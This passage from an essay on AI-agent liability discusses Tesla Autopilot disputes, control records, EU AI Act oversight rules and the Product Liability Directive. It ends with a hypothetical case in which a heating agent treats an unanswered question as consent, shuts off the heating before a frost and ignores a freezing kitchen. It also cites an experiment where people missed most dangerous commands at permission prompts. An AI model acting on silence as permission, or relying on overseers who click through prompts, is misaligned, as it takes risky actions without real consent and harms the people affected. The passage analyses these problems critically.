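In the Florida dispute, both sides agreed that Autopilot was on to some degree, but disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled its speed control and emergency braking. A record of only whether the agent was on would not have settled this. The two sides also fought over how Tesla had handled the crash data. Tesla complains that the victims' lawyers told the jury there had been a cover-up, although the judge had found no bad faith. If the car had given both sides the same complete record on the day of the crash, they would have had much less to argue about.

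A good record of who had control can clear a manufacturer as well as a user. When a Tesla crashed into a home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, US investigators found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Insurers need the same information to decide claims, as Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes.

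For an agent in a home or on a computer, the record should contain:

- who or what controlled each function, and the time of every change
- the level of autonomy in force, who chose it, and whether it was the maker's default
- the exact words of each question or warning, when it was sent, delivered and opened, and any reply
- the readings and forecasts the agent had when it acted, and the rule it applied
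- every override, fault and fallback, with the software version

The record should show when each question was delivered, because a question sent to a phone on a plane has not reached anybody. It should also include the exact wording, because "Save energy tonight?" and "Turn off the heating during a frost?" may describe the same action. The devices, not the agent, should write the record as events happen. Users should be able to get a copy without the maker's permission, and neither the user nor the maker should be able to edit it.

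Such a record also reveals when people are at home, so it should include changes of control rather than video or conversations. Routine entries should be deleted after a few months unless something has gone wrong. A few months is long enough for a frozen pipe, but a tax agent's record would have to last for years.

### What EU law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

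Article 14 does not apply yet, because an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed it from 2 August 2026. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Machinery no longer falls directly under the Act, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, though the European Commission can add similar requirements through machinery law.

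Article 14 doesn't cover an ordinary home assistant. An AI safety component in a town's heating network could be high-risk, but an agent that runs one family's radiators normally isn't. An AI part that keeps a gas boiler safe might be an exception, because gas appliances have their own safety law. The family has no oversight duties, since the Act exempts people who use AI for personal purposes. However, since 2 August 2026 the Act has required that the assistant's users be told they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious.

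The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will matter far more in the home. It covers products that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older products. The new directive expressly treats software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court may consider the product's ability to learn after its sale and how people could be expected to use it. The manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by its own updates, and cannot use its terms of service to avoid liability.

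The Directive also gives companies a reason to keep good records, because a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply.

Compensation covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work, but not purely financial loss. So the Directive would help someone whose agent burst a pipe, but someone whose agent bought a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city would have to rely on contract and consumer law.

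### Can people do what oversight rules ask?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, doubts that rules like Article 14 can work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly lack the abilities these policies depend on. They are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and their corrections often make its decisions worse. In his view, such rules create a false sense of security that helps governments justify using flawed algorithms. The rules also let agencies and vendors shift the blame to frontline staff, as Elish argued about a different setting.

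In the August 2026 experiment with permission prompts, testers stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, which supports Green's view. Making the testers "aware of automation bias" would have been a weak remedy, because people can know they tend to click through prompts and still do it.

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it puts duties on the designer as well as the overseer. If an interface leads almost everyone to approve a dangerous action, its designer has arguably failed to make oversight effective. They can also point out that overseers do more than catch errors. A doctor may know something missing from the patient's file, and someone refused a loan may need a person with the power to reverse the decision.

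These replies show that human oversight can be useful, but not that any particular arrangement works. Under Green's proposal, a government agency would have to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and present evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could review its case before the system went into use. That seems right for high-risk systems. A small company selling a lamp controller could not reasonably run such studies, but the maker of an agent that controls home heating could test what happens when people don't answer its questions.

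### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues, who defined the five user roles, propose that an outside body issue certificates for agents. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and operating environment. The developer would have to provide evidence for that level and reapply after a significant change.

Certificates would make some disputes much simpler. If a certificate covered only highways and the company let the agent run on country roads, the company would have exceeded a public limit, not just ignored its own manual. The UK's authorisation scheme for cars similarly specifies the locations and circumstances in which each self-driving feature is authorised.

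The proposed certificate suits a car or a heating controller better than a general assistant. A household can connect a new tool to an assistant in an afternoon, and the assistant's developer may update the model several times a year. The certificate would be either out of date most of the time or too broad to guarantee much. In addition, the test that Feng and colleagues suggest measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, but not the damage it does when it fails.

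Elish's account of aviation also suggests that if certifiers test the software alone and assume that a person will answer its questions, a certificate could become a reason to blame the person who didn't answer. Certificates would be worth having for agents that can injure people or damage buildings, provided that the tests include real users, unanswered questions and the fallback. For most other agents, a clear list of permissions and a good record would probably achieve more for less money.

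### Who pays for the frozen pipes?

Suppose Lena lives on the upper floor of an old house near Innsbruck, Austria. In January 2027 she buys a software agent to control her heating. The agent asks her a question while she is on a plane, gets no answer and turns the heating off. Two nights later a pipe bursts and causes €12,000 of damage to her kitchen. The record reads as follows.

| Time | Event |
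| --- | --- |
| Set-up | Lena keeps the maker's default: "If you don't reply, the agent will decide" |
| Friday 17.02 | The forecast is −14 degrees. The agent asks: "Nobody is home. Turn the heating off until Monday and save €25?" |
| Friday 19.02 | The phone has not received the question. The agent turns the heating off |
| Friday 21.40 | Lena lands and opens the question and a second message: "Heating off until Monday" |
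| Saturday 22.10 | The kitchen is at 3 degrees. The agent takes no action |
| Sunday 05.30 | A sensor detects a leak |

The agent cannot pay damages or learn from punishment, so its share of the responsibility belongs to the company that made it. That share should be large, because the company treated silence as permission for an action that could cause permanent damage, and the agent had not checked that the question had arrived. The agent had the forecast but no minimum temperature to protect the pipes, and on Saturday night it did nothing about a kitchen that was close to freezing.

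Lena bears some responsibility because she read the second message about 32 hours before the leak and could have turned the heating back on from her phone. But the messages mentioned a saving and didn't mention frost, and most people would expect a heating agent to protect the pipes. Keeping a default setting is weak evidence that she accepted this risk. A fair division would be about 80% to the maker and 20% to Lena, so the maker would pay €9,600. Another judge could reasonably set the maker's share at 70% or 90%. The Directive allows this kind of reduction when the injured person was partly at fault. Article 14 would not help her, because this is not a high-risk system.

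The result would be different if a screen had warned Lena that pipes could freeze, and she had still chosen to let the agent turn the heating off without asking her, then disabled the frost protection. Most of the loss should then be hers, because she would have known the risk and removed the safeguard.

The water also ruins the ceiling of Lena's downstairs neighbour, who chose no settings and received no messages. Under the Directive, the maker must compensate the neighbour in full even though Lena was partly to blame, but it can then try to recover Lena's share from her. In Florida, Tesla's share was a third of the compensation for two people who had been standing beside a parked car.
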